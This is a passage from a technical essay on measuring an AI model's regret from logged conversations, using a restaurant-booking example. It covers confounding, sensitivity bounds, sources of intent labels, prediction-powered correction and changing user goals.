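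The direct remedy is exploration, or trying the missing actions on real users. Booking B for a thousand randomly chosen users would lose about 320 successful bookings. Only about 300 of those users would have wanted B, and the estimate of their success rate would have a standard error of about 0.023.

In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) reduce the burden of exploration by exploring only the actions on which the log has too little data. For the restaurant assistant, asking first would be even less of a burden, and users who want B would get bookings there. Where a question can't settle the matter, exploration supplies the missing averages but does not narrow the range from 0.56 to 0.80.

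If exploration is too risky, the developer can report a range. With correct intent labels but no bookings at B, the success rate there could be anything from 0 to 1, so the oracle's value is between 0.56 and 0.86. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, get narrower ranges by assuming that average rewards change only gradually between similar cases. Similarly, a developer who is confident that the success rate at B is within 0.10 of the rate at A can narrow the range to 0.77–0.83. This assumption may be wrong if the two branches use different booking sites.

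### Goals that the assistant knew but did not record

The estimates can also fail when the logging assistant had information about users that the log doesn't contain. Suppose that in half of all sessions, the assistant can tell from its memory of earlier chats which branch the user wants, and books that branch. In the other half, it picks a branch at random. The log records the request, the booking and the result, but not what was in memory.

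Out of every 100 sessions, the assistant books A in 35 because of its memory and in 25 by chance, so the overall propensity of booking A is 0.6. The 35 bookings from memory are all for users who want A, and 28 of them succeed. Of the 25 random ones, 17.5 are for users who want A, and 14 succeed. An evaluator who uses the overall propensity gets

value of always booking A = 0.42 / 0.6 = 0.70

The true value of always booking A is 0.56. The estimate is too high because 87.5% of the users for whom the assistant booked A wanted A, compared with 70% of all users. The estimate for always booking B is also too high, at 0.45 instead of 0.24. These errors make always booking A seem as good as asking first. Even an evaluator who knew that the oracle's value was 0.80 would calculate the regret of always booking A as 0.10 instead of 0.24.

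This is *confounding*, in which something unrecorded influences both the action and the result. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, explains that standard off-policy methods assume there is none, so that the action depends only on the recorded context and independent randomness. When this assumption is false, even infinite data may not reveal an action's effect. The risk is greatest when evaluators reconstruct propensities afterwards, as Ozolcer and Bae did for their health coach, because the assistant may have reacted to something not in the log.

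The developer can solve most of the problem by saving the memory and the actual propensities. The propensity of booking A was 1 when memory pointed to A, 0 when it pointed to B, and 0.5 when there was no memory. With these propensities, the inverse propensity estimate is 0.28 from the sessions with memory and 0.28 from the others, which gives the correct total of 0.56. The total is correct partly by luck. The assistant never booked A for users whose memory pointed to B, so the estimator assigns a value of 0 to booking A for them, which happens to be the true value. The developer could avoid relying on luck by using only the sessions without memory, provided that users with and without memory want A equally often.

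If nobody saved the memory, a randomised experiment can replace the missing information. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) consider people who choose which language model to use. Someone who likes concise writing may pick a concise model and also rate it more highly, so average ratings in the log don't show how each model would do if everyone used it. The researchers combine a small experiment that assigns models at random with a replay that generates each model's output for stored requests. This is enough to estimate each model's average value, and the large log only makes the estimates more precise.

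If the restaurant assistant ignores what it remembers and picks a branch at random, the value of those sessions also falls, from 0.80 to 0.40. Jin and Syrgkanis's proof also covers only single replies from a model given nothing beyond the stored input. In a longer conversation, the user's unrecorded goal affects their later messages and therefore the model's replies.

### Limiting how much the hidden information could matter

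When an experiment is impossible, an evaluator can calculate how far the hidden information could have distorted the result. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019) describe the influence of hidden information with a number, Γ (gamma). Two users who look identical in the log may have different odds of getting one action instead of another because of what the log omits, and Γ is the largest factor by which those odds may differ. If Γ is 1, the hidden information had no influence on which action a user got.

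In the memory example, a user who wants A gets A with probability 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1), and a user who wants B gets A with probability 0.25 (odds of 1 to 3). The true Γ is therefore 9, but the log is not enough to determine it.

To find the range for a given Γ, start with the 60% of sessions in which the assistant booked A. They contribute 0.42 whatever Γ is. The uncertainty is about the other 40%, whose users never got A. Under Namkoong and colleagues' model, the success rate that those users would have had with A is at least

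0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × Γ)

and at most

0.7 × Γ / (0.7 × Γ + 0.3)

Multiplying each limit by 0.4 and adding 0.42 gives the range for always booking A.

| Assumed Γ | Value of always booking A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.64–0.75 |
| 9 | 0.50–0.80 |
| No limit | 0.42–0.82 |

The last row matches the bounds that Tian and Pearl derive without any assumption about the hidden information. The range for Γ = 2 doesn't contain the true value of 0.56, and no range does until Γ is about 4.3. An evaluator who underestimates the assistant's hidden knowledge will therefore report a range that is narrow and wrong. Namkoong and colleagues advise choosing Γ with the help of experts, such as the doctors who made the decisions. For an assistant, the expert could be an engineer who knows what was in the model's input.

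One can also calculate how large Γ must be before a conclusion fails. Namkoong and colleagues simulated patients with sepsis whose unrecorded illnesses influenced their doctors' first decision about antibiotics, with a true Γ of 5. Using their method, they could confirm that giving antibiotics immediately was better for any Γ up to 5.6. With a cruder method, they could no longer confirm this once Γ reached 1.75.

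Those results assume that hidden information affects only one decision. If it affects every turn of a conversation, small distortions multiply. Suppose half of users will be satisfied and half dissatisfied, whatever the assistant does. At each turn, the assistant asks a question with probability 0.59 if the user will be satisfied and 0.41 if not, which corresponds to a Γ of 2. Among conversations where it asks at all ten turns, satisfied users outnumber the others by 32 to 1. An estimate taken directly from the log would be that always asking satisfies 97% of users, when the true figure is 50%.

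### Reporting a range for regret

An evaluator without intent labels should report regret as a range and report sampling error separately. A trial with 10,000 bookings at each branch would estimate the two averages to within about 0.01, but the regret of always booking A could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.24. Shahn warns that the bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, may not be valid for the ends of the range because they involve maxima and minima.

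Even without intent labels, a range for the oracle's value can guide decisions. An assistant that always books A fails on 44 of every 100 bookings. Because the oracle's value is at most 0.80, not knowing the branch can explain at most 24 of those failures. A developer can also rule out any plan for discovering users' goals that loses more than 0.24 per session.

Combining a log with a trial can raise the lower limit on the oracle's value when the log reflects hidden knowledge. The assistant with the unrecorded memory succeeded in 60% of sessions, while no fixed choice does better than 56%. An oracle could have made all the same bookings, so its value is at least 0.60. Tian and Pearl's formulas for combined data give the same result, a regret between 0.04 and 0.24. The memory biased the estimate of always booking A, but it also provides evidence that knowing the goal is useful.

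The range of possible oracle values becomes much less informative as the number of possible actions grows. If a restaurant had five branches, each the right one for a fifth of users, booking any one of them would be worth 0.16, and the oracle's value could be from 0.16 to 0.80. With ten actions that each succeed 16% of the time, the upper limit is 1. An assistant that writes free text has far more than ten possible replies, so without some record of what users wanted, a log of its conversations may rule out almost no values for the oracle.

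## Finding out what the user wanted

To calculate regret, an evaluator needs a record of what the user wanted in each session, called an *intent label*. The user can supply it before or after the conversation, or another person or a model can infer it from the conversation. The evaluator can sometimes infer it from what the user does later, such as cancelling a table at branch A and booking one at branch B.

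| Source of the label | What it can capture | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, beforehand | The goal before the assistant has influenced it, including unstated requirements | The user's time | Writing down the goal prompts a fuller request than usual |
| User, afterwards | The goal, and requirements the user noticed only on seeing the result | The user's time; many never reply | Hindsight and forgetting |
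| Outside annotator | Whatever a careful reader can infer | Wages, and a stranger reads the conversation | Assuming the most common goal |
| Model | The same, for every conversation in the log | Very little | Assuming the most common goal, or inventing requirements |
| Later behaviour | What users did about a bad result | Almost nothing | Mistaking silence for success |

### How wrong labels change regret

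The simplest way to use labels is to count a loss of 0.8 whenever the assistant books a different branch from the one on the label. Suppose annotators see only a request for a table on Friday, know that most people want A, and label every request A. An assistant that always books A then matches every label, so its regret appears to be zero instead of 0.24. An assistant that always books the branch the user wanted would disagree with 30% of the labels, so its regret would appear to be 0.24 instead of zero. Scoring against these labels ranks the two assistants in the wrong order, and collecting more labels of the same kind would not correct the error.

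If the annotators have no such bias but flip 10% of the labels at random, the assistant that always books the wanted branch disagrees with a tenth of the labels and shows a false regret of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. For the assistant that always books A, the measured share of users who want B is 34% instead of 30%, so its regret rises only from 0.24 to 0.272. Random errors therefore distort the scores of good assistants most and make good and bad assistants look more alike.

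If an assistant books the wrong branch for a share m of users, and a share e of the labels are flipped, the booking and the label will differ in a share

m + e × (1 − 2m)

of sessions. An evaluator who knows e can work backwards to m. Here, (0.34 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.30. But finding e requires some correct labels to compare with.

The same mistakes can also make regret too low. Suppose the evaluator uses real outcomes from a randomised trial to estimate the value of an oracle that follows the labels. With a tenth of the labels flipped, that oracle books the wrong branch for a tenth of users, and its value falls from 0.80 to 0.72. The regret of always booking A then appears to be 0.16, and the assistant that always books the wanted branch appears to beat the oracle by 0.08. A negative regret like this is a warning that the labels are poor.

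Studies of labels often report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Annotators who always answer A agree with 70% of users, but their kappa is 0 because they would agree just as often without reading the requests. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, kappa is about 0.77. Most researchers would be pleased with that, but the false regret is 0.08, nearly as much as the 0.10 lost by asking a question.

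### Asking the user

Only the user can report a requirement that left no trace in the conversation. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected such reports from 1,058 people as they chatted with one of 20 models. Each person chose two everyday tasks and had ten minutes for each. They annotated their own messages with their reasons for sending them, and the replies with their reactions. The model never saw these notes.

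Some of the 10,174 notes contain what an oracle would need. One user asked an ordinary question about preparing for a trip. According to the notes, they were nervous about travelling abroad and were going to a conference, which the model's checklist ignored. Other notes, such as "trying to conclude", would not help anyone do the task better. About 30% of the reasons concerned the user's circumstances and constraints or what they expected of the answer's content and style.

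Collecting notes may also change the conversation. Jin and colleagues warn that people who expect to explain themselves may form clearer intentions, because clear ones are easier to write down. Someone who has just noted that they want branch B for its ramp is also more likely to name B in the request. If writing notes led half of all users to name their branch, an assistant that books A unless told otherwise would have a measured regret of 0.12 instead of 0.24.

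Asking users afterwards what they wanted doesn't affect their request, but hindsight can change their answer. A user who wanted B, got a table at A and had a pleasant evening may say that A was what they meant. If a quarter of the users who wanted B did this, the measured regret of always booking A would fall to 0.18. Hindsight favours whichever assistant handled the booking, which is a particular problem when comparing two assistants. Asking after the request but before the user sees the result avoids this problem but interrupts the user.

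People may also remember their own use of AI poorly. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 people how often they used AI in each of eight roles, such as making a decision for them or setting out their options. A model then labelled 140,834 messages from the participants' chat histories. Only 12 participants had correctly named the role they used AI in most often, but after seeing the model's report, 92% agreed that it was accurate. (The paper uses "oracle" in a different sense, to mean an authority that people consult on personal questions.)

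Perhaps the participants had never noticed their own habits. They may have understood the roles differently from the model, a possibility Cheng and colleagues raise, or accepted a plausible report because it came with charts and examples. A user's approval of a model's label is therefore weaker evidence than a label the user supplies without seeing the model's. But the study asked about habits over months, and someone who made a booking a minute ago has much less to remember.

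Asking users about a query soon after they enter it doesn't help if the question confuses them. *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries* (2012) reports that searchers gave unsatisfactory labels when they classified a query they had just entered, as did outsiders who classified other people's queries. Both groups had detailed instructions but seemed to understand little of the task. It is safer to ask "Which branch did you want?" than to ask what type of intent the user had.

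### Judging other people's requests

Search companies have long paid people to judge results for queries taken from company logs, so the judges are usually rating results for strangers' searches. For *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (2013), Chouldechova and Mease wanted to find out what is lost when the judge didn't write the query. They asked paid assessors to contribute searches from their own Google histories and collected 23,530 queries over 19 weeks.

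In six experiments, assessors saw two lists of ten results side by side and picked the one they would prefer if they had entered the query. Each query went to its owner and five other assessors, and the screen didn't show whose it was. In five of the experiments, the researchers had made one list worse on average, for example by moving good results down. Assessors scored 1 for choosing the better list, −1 for choosing the worse one, and 0 for no preference.

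Owners had the higher average score in all five, by 0.003 to 0.049, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The averages ranged from about 0.03 to 0.37. The table gives the smallest number of assessors needed to establish that each change made the results worse.

| How the worse list differed | Owners | Non-owners |
|---|---|---|
| Most results came from much further down the ranking | 19 | 24 |
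| Two high results changed places with two lower ones | 191 | 322 |
| Two weaker results moved into second and third place | 60 | 60 |
| One weaker result moved into fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| The search left out the query's third word | 24 | 43 |

Using owners reduced the number needed by between 0% and 44%. The largest reduction came from leaving out a word, the change most like an incomplete request. When "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" lost "Mastercard", the owner could judge better than a stranger how much that mattered.

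The sixth experiment suggests that non-owners can be wrong as a group, as well as less consistent than owners. Hiring more of them would make up for the inconsistency but not for a shared error. The experiment tested a real change that Google was considering. Non-owners disliked it, while owners were roughly neutral, and measurements from live traffic were also much closer to neutral. Chouldechova and Mease could not reveal what the change was, so this case is only suggestive.

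Choosing between two lists is easier than working out what somebody wanted, so outsiders may do worse with intent labels than they did here. The scoring may also understate what owners know, because an owner with an unusual goal could correctly prefer the list that was worse on average and lose a point for it. But Chouldechova and Mease cite an earlier study by Ellen Voorhees in which replacing the judgments of topic authors with other people's made little difference to how search systems compared. Outsiders' labels may therefore be good enough to rank assistants even when they give the wrong regret.

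Strangers do much worse at labelling feelings. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 people submit 729 of their own social media posts and mark the emotions in them, using a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six strangers and five language models then labelled each post. Their agreement with the writers on individual emotions, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45. The models identified about half of the emotions the writers reported, while the strangers identified a quarter to a third. When they named an emotion, the models were right about as often as the strangers. Strangers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did slightly better than others.

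Intent should be easier to label than emotion, because people write requests so that someone will act on them. But this applies only to stated intent, since a stranger can't identify unstated intent any more easily than an unexpressed feeling. Some of the disagreement may also come from the writers, who were labelling posts up to a year old.

Most studies of chatbot logs report how well outsiders agree with one another instead. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of conversations with coding agents, two annotators sorted prompts into seven kinds of intent with a kappa of 0.71. Kappa was 0.67 for prompts to the chatbot Grok in *Asking Grok* (2026), and between 0.54 and 0.58 for students' messages to ChatGPT in *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025). Judging whether the user got what they came for seems harder. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two of the researchers read 300 conversations from WildChat, a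 public collection of ChatGPT logs, and decided whether each was completed, partly completed or not completed. They agreed on 62%, a kappa of 0.25. Many of the disagreements were over conversations with no real task, such as one where the user only said "Hi".

High agreement between outside annotators suggests that their instructions are clear, but it is little evidence that their labels match what users wanted. Two annotators who both assume that users want A will agree every time and be wrong about 30% of users. Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability and validity of query intent assessments*, note that most research on search intent uses labels from people other than the searchers, and that researchers have checked these labels by measuring agreement between assessors. To allow a better test, Sappelli, Verberne and colleagues (2012), in *Collection and Analysis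 of Ground Truth Data for Query Intent*, had people label their own queries by what they hoped to find.

### Labelling with a model

Microsoft uses searchers' own judgments to choose a model that then labels Bing search results on a large scale. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) describes how staff, contractors and members of the public marked results of their own searches as good, neutral or bad, at or near the time they searched. This produced about 2.5 million pairs in which the searcher preferred one result to the other. The researchers then looked for the model and prompt whose labels most often matched the searcher's preference.

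The table compares the winner, a version of GPT-4, with Bing's human labellers. Accuracy and cost are relative to a typical crowd worker, someone recruited online for small paid tasks.

| Labeller | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd worker | – | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 |
| Employees | +24% | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |

The model was more accurate than employees at 1/160 of the cost. But its performance depended heavily on the prompt. On a public set of 3,000 judgments by people who had devised the search topics, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 across 32 prompts. When one of the best prompts was paraphrased, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and there was no obvious reason why some wordings did better than others. An evaluator who writes a single reasonable prompt and never tests it against users may therefore get poor labels without knowing it.

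Thomas and colleagues also have trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's work every week. This can catch a sudden change, but the assessors are outsiders and may share the model's mistaken assumptions. The researchers point out that if labellers systematically misunderstand what searchers need, more labels from them won't help.

Bing's results apply only partly to intent labels, because its test data described what each searcher needed. Thomas and colleagues expect the labels to be less accurate without that description. The experiment mainly tested whether a model can judge if a page meets a known need, whereas a model producing an intent label has to work out the need.

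Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 read each conversation and guess why the user had sent the latest message. A second model scored the guesses against the users' own notes on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.93, where 3 means that a guess captured part of the reason but missed its core. Guesses about how users reacted to replies averaged 2.54, even though the models could also see the user's next message if there was one. Newer models may guess better, but they still can't infer a constraint that the user never hinted at. These scores don't measure how often a model would do the wrong thing, since it can misjudge why someone wants branch B and still book it.

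Models can also infer requirements that users don't have. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used models to extract facts about users from real conversations and decide which should affect the answer to a new request. The models marked 20–40% more facts as relevant than human annotators did. Among extracted facts that annotators doubted, more than half of the problems came from the models reading too much into slight evidence, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French.

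Those annotators were outsiders too, so the study doesn't establish what the users would have considered relevant. But if models overreach in the same way when they label intent, an assistant's measured regret will include penalties for ignoring wishes that users never had. A small classifier trained on the modest set of human annotations caught 93% of the problematic facts, although about 41% of the facts it flagged were acceptable. In a test on 250 facts, sending the flagged ones back to the model for revision raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

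### Later behaviour

A user who cancels a table at A and books one at B has given the evaluator a fairly convincing label with no extra work. Most dissatisfied users give less evidence. In the conversations that Jin and colleagues collected, users' private notes revealed 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, but their messages revealed only 450. Suppose that 45% of the restaurant users who want B rebook, and the evaluator assumes that everyone else wanted A. The evaluator would then label 13.5% of users as wanting B and estimate the regret of always booking A at 0.108, less than half its true value.

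Some users will rebook because their plans changed. So, like satisfaction ratings, later behaviour is better for choosing which sessions to ask users about than for labelling every session.

### Privacy and missing users

A user's goal can be more private than their request. Someone who asks for a restaurant table reveals little, but they may need a step-free entrance for a medical reason. Chouldechova and Mease told assessors not to submit highly personal searches. This was sensible, but it excluded some of the searches whose goals a stranger might find hardest to guess.

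Cheng and colleagues studied chat histories without keeping them. Participants uploaded their histories to a tool that sent the text to Google's Gemini model for labelling. They then downloaded a file of labels, timestamps and statistics, which they could inspect before deciding whether to give it to the researchers. This protects participants' privacy from the researchers, but not from Google. Because the text isn't kept, nobody can relabel it if the categories turn out to be wrong.

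Even careful studies lose many participants. Of the 139 people who qualified for Cheng and colleagues' study, 52 completed it. Chouldechova and Mease could use only 39–55% of the queries in each experiment, because many assessors never finished their tasks. The queries also had about half as many spelling errors as ordinary Google searches. Users willing to label their requests may write clearer ones, which would make measured regret too low.

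### Correcting model labels with a sample from users

Labels from users are accurate but scarce, and labels from models are plentiful but biased. An evaluator can combine them, starting with a model that lists several possible goals and gives each a probability. For a request that doesn't name the branch, a good label is "A with probability 0.7, B with probability 0.3". The estimated regret for that session is

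f = sum over goals g of q(g) × [V(oracle, g) − V(assistant, g)]

where q(g) is the probability of goal g, and each value is the average result for a user who has that goal. For the assistant that always books A, this is again 0.24. A model that gave only the likeliest goal would answer A, and the regret would be zero even though the label was right for 70% of users. The oracle has to choose separately for each goal before the evaluator averages. If it saw only the probabilities, it would know no more than the assistant.

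The next step is to ask users from randomly chosen sessions what they wanted, soon after the request and without showing them the model's answer. They should be able to reply that either branch would do or that they hadn't decided, because forcing a choice would record a goal they didn't have. If the assistant already asks a clarifying question in a random tenth of sessions, as the logging policy in the earlier example did, the answers can also serve as labels. Users give these answers before seeing any result, so hindsight doesn't affect them, but they cover only what the assistant asked.

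The evaluator then uses the users' answers to correct the model's. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 under the name *prediction-powered inference*. Suppose the model has labelled N sessions and users have labelled n of them. Let f be a session's regret according to the model's label, and y its regret according to the user's. Then

estimated regret = (1/N) × sum of f over all N sessions + (1/n) × sum of (y − f) over the n sessions with both labels

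The first term is the model's estimate, and the second is its average error, measured on the n users who gave answers. If those users are a random sample and their answers are correct, the corrected estimate is right on average, however bad the model's labels are. The doubly robust estimator corrects predicted rewards in much the same way.

Suppose the assistant always books A and the log contains 10,000 sessions. The model gives each session one label. It labels 20% of sessions B, which covers two-thirds of the users who want B, and labels the rest A. The average regret estimated from these labels is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The evaluator then asks 300 randomly chosen users which they wanted. About 30 of them wanted B but were labelled A, and each adds 0.8 to the sum of errors. The correction is therefore 30 × 0.8 / 300 = 0.08, which raises the estimate to 0.24.

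| Labels used | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from the model | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| 300 from users | 0.24 | 0.021 |
| Both, with the correction | 0.24 | 0.014 |

The model's labels alone give a precise estimate that is wrong by a third. With the correction, 300 user labels are as informative as more than 600 would be alone. If asking a question lowers the value of that session to the user by 0.10, asking 300 users lowers the average value over the 10,000 sessions by only 0.003.

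The gain in precision depends on how closely the model's labels match the users'. If the model picked a branch at random, the corrected estimate would still be right on average, but its standard error would rise to about 0.03, higher than with the 300 user labels alone. To prevent this, an evaluator can multiply f by a weight between 0 and 1 in both terms of the formula. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 leaves only the user labels. The less the model's labels agree with the users', the smaller the weight should be.

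The accuracy of the corrected estimate depends on which users reply. Suppose that 40% of the users who wanted B answer the question, because the booking annoyed them, but only 20% of the others do. About 46% of the replies then come from users who wanted B. The estimated regret would be 0.37 from the replies alone and 0.28 after the correction, so using the model's labels removes about two-thirds of the error. An evaluator can reduce the rest by giving more weight to replies from the kinds of users who seldom reply, or by trying hard to reach a small random sample of those who didn't reply.

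## Goals that are unformed, changing or hidden from inference

An oracle assistant can know the user's intent from the start only if the user has one by then. In the restaurant example, each user wants A or B before typing anything and still wants it when the booking is made. Real users may be undecided or may change their minds later, and their actions are not always a good guide to what they want. In these cases, an evaluator has to decide what the oracle is supposed to know.

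### Preferences that form during the conversation

Someone buying their first hiking boots can name a size, a colour and a budget, but not a tread depth if they don't know that depth affects which ground is safe to walk on. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) represents such people with a model called CoPref. Each user has a target item whose features determine what they would prefer, but at any moment they have formed preferences about only some of those features. This set, the *preference state*, starts small and grows when the assistant mentions a feature in a way that helps the user form an opinion.

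Users need different help to state a preference, depending on the feature. For a *search feature*, such as price, they only need to be asked. For an *experience feature*, such as sequins on a jumper, they need to see real products. For a *credence feature*, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, they need an explanation. In the model, one suitable message is enough for users to form a preference, and they never forget or revise it, so they are easier to help than real people.

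To check the model, the researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Those who asked for examples could then state a preference 85% of the time, compared with 75% for those who asked for an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone, so a question that works for one user may be useless for another.

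CoShop is a shopping benchmark built on CoPref, with 100 simulated users each for clothes, films and books. Each user represents a real person, and the target is the last item that person bought or rated at least four stars out of five. The assistant has up to five turns of conversation, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user picks one, relying only on the preferences they have formed. *Team accuracy* is the share of users who pick the target. An assistant can fail even when it recommends the target, because the user may not recognise it.

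Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received the full list of preferences, but its team accuracy with CoPref users was 27.6%. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when users could answer any question, but 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations. A test whose users always know what they want would therefore have overstated GPT-5.2's accuracy by 29 points. No model helped users form more than 54% of their preferences on average, and none volunteered explanations of technical features. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini's product descriptions with complete ones raised its team accuracy from 36% to 46%.

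The losses in CoShop are probably larger than real ones because only the exact target counts, even if the user would have liked another of the 37,570 garments in the clothing catalogue just as much. Saracay and colleagues also infer each user's categories from past purchases, and some of the results are odd. For example, the name of a book's author is a credence feature for all 100 readers, although many people choose books by author.

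The same problem can arise at the restaurant if half of the users don't know how the branches differ. When the assistant asks these users which branch they want, they can't say, so it books A. If it described the branches, they would come to prefer A or B in the usual proportions. Asking without a description is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.56 − 0.10 = 0.58, barely more than the 0.56 from always booking A. If including a description raises the penalty for asking to 0.15, asking is worth 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65.

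We can still calculate regret from these values if the oracle knows which branch each user would prefer once informed. The regret is 0.22 for asking and 0.15 for describing the branches. The oracle now knows more about the user's tastes than the user does, which is reasonable as long as the user would form the same preference from accurate information however the assistant presented it.

*ACCORD* (2026) tests four patterns of preference in shopping and travel booking, with 100 scenarios for each. The table shows how well Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested, satisfied each kind of preference when it completed the task. A score of 1 is perfect.

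| Pattern | Example | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated | The user gives a shoe size only if asked | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | The user would like a king-size room but could do without | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | The user wants a colour that is out of stock and would accept another | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | The user wants carbon-fibre plates in a running shoe after hearing of them | 0.23 | 0.65 |

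The scores for flexible preferences overstate performance because missing one still earns partial credit. The 0.23 is also uncertain, since the shopping scenarios contain only about 35 triggered preferences. But Claude clearly had difficulty satisfying everything at once, doing so in only 26% of shopping scenarios and 21% of travel scenarios. Prompting it to consider at every step whether it was unsure of the user's preferences made almost no difference.

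An assistant earns full credit for an unachievable preference if the user accepts the fallback. This suits a measure of regret, because an oracle couldn't sell an out-of-stock colour either. The rule would be dangerous if the assistant could also decide what counts as unavailable. Triggered preferences raise a similar concern. A user who never hears of carbon-fibre plates doesn't miss them, and an assistant that mentions them may be giving useful advice or creating a want.

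### Goals that change

A user with a settled goal may still change it. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turn ordinary test problems into conversations in which the user reveals a detail, revises one, or switches to a related task. They write each conversation backwards from the original problem, so the user's last goal is always the original one and the existing answer key still works. The main test includes two changes of each type. Only the final answer is scored, so a wrong answer to an earlier task doesn't lower the score by itself.

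GPT-5.5 solved 99.0% of maths problems stated in one message and 80.5% after six changes. On software repairs it fell from 86% to 80%. Switching tasks lowered its maths score the most, to 87.5% after just two switches, compared with 97.0% after two revisions. Some weaker results have little to do with intent. For example, GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to zero on software repairs, where it often used up its tool-call allowance.

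In one experiment, Tack and colleagues came close to running an oracle by restating, at every turn, everything the user had revealed about the current goal. With two task switches, this raised GPT-5.5's score on database queries from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the whole request came in one message. So 10 of the 15 points lost came from losing track of the goal. The old conversation may have been distracting enough to account for the other five, but on a set of 100 problems, that is a difference of only five problems.

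Users also suggest changes and then decide against them. Intent-Eval, the benchmark in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, compares accepted and rejected changes on 414 tasks. In one task, a shopper who needs four bags of something asks about buying two instead, then either accepts or rejects the idea. The benchmark scores the final answer against the requirement still in effect. Another version adds two clarifying questions from the user that change nothing. The table gives average accuracy across eight models, with single-message versions of the same tasks for comparison.

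| What the user does | Requirement that counts | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the task | Original | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Adds clarifying questions | Original | – | 51.0% |
| Suggests a change, then rejects it | Original | 84.2% | 47.4% |
| Suggests a change, then accepts it | Revised | 85.1% | 49.9% |

Models solved 90.9% of the revised tasks when a single message stated the new requirement directly, so the tasks themselves were not much harder. Rejected ideas did slightly more harm than accepted ones. In conversations that went wrong only after a rejection, about 60% of the final answers contained the rejected content. Accuracy fell further with more rejections. In a test of four models, four rejected suggestions lowered accuracy by 21 points, while four clarifications lowered it by 8.

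Training can recover some of this loss. The researchers gave one copy of a model only the requirements still in effect, then trained a second copy, which saw the whole conversation, to match the first copy's responses. The first copy served as a practical oracle. Across four fairly small models, average accuracy rose from 40% to 51%.

A regret calculation can handle changing goals if the oracle knows the user's goal at each moment but not what the user will want later. Suppose one restaurant user in ten switches from A to B after the assistant has made a booking that nobody can change. An oracle that foresaw the switch would book B for those users from the start and earn 0.08 more on average than one that knew only the current goal. The assistant couldn't have earned that 0.08 by asking questions, because the users didn't know they would switch.

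In both benchmarks, the user changes their mind according to a script, so nothing the assistant does can affect the new goal. This makes it safe to score the assistant by the latest goal, but a deployed assistant may have helped to change the user's goal.

### Separating goals from mistakes

Suppose a user booking a restaurant types branch A's name in every request. The obvious explanation is that they want A, but they could also want B and always confuse the two names. Their requests would be the same either way, so another year of requests wouldn't show which explanation is right. Booking A has no regret if they want A and a regret of 0.8 if they want B.

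Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a goal R and a *planner* p, which turns the goal into behaviour and includes all the person's skills and errors. An observer who knows the behaviour π perfectly knows only that

p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any goal, some planner connects the two. The simplest one produces that behaviour whatever the goal is.

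In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (2017), Armstrong illustrates the point with a machine that starts by pressing button 0 and switches between buttons 0 and 1 each time an outsider presses button X. Its behaviour fits three possible goals: pressing button 0, with X making it malfunction; pressing button 1, with X repairing it; or pressing whichever button X selects.

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't solve the problem. Reversing both parts of the true explanation of someone's behaviour produces one in which the person wants the opposite of what they really want and pursues it in exactly the wrong way. This explanation fits the same behaviour and is about as simple, because it adds only two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated than some absurd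 ones, such as that the person has no goal and merely follows a routine. Even if they are wrong about this, the reversed explanation would still be a problem.

Without further assumptions, any policy could have large regret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that every policy has, for some possible goal, at least half the greatest regret any policy could have. In the restaurant example, the greatest regret from booking the wrong branch is 0.8. If nothing users say is informative, the safest assistant flips a coin between A and B, which gives a regret of 0.4 whatever the user wants.

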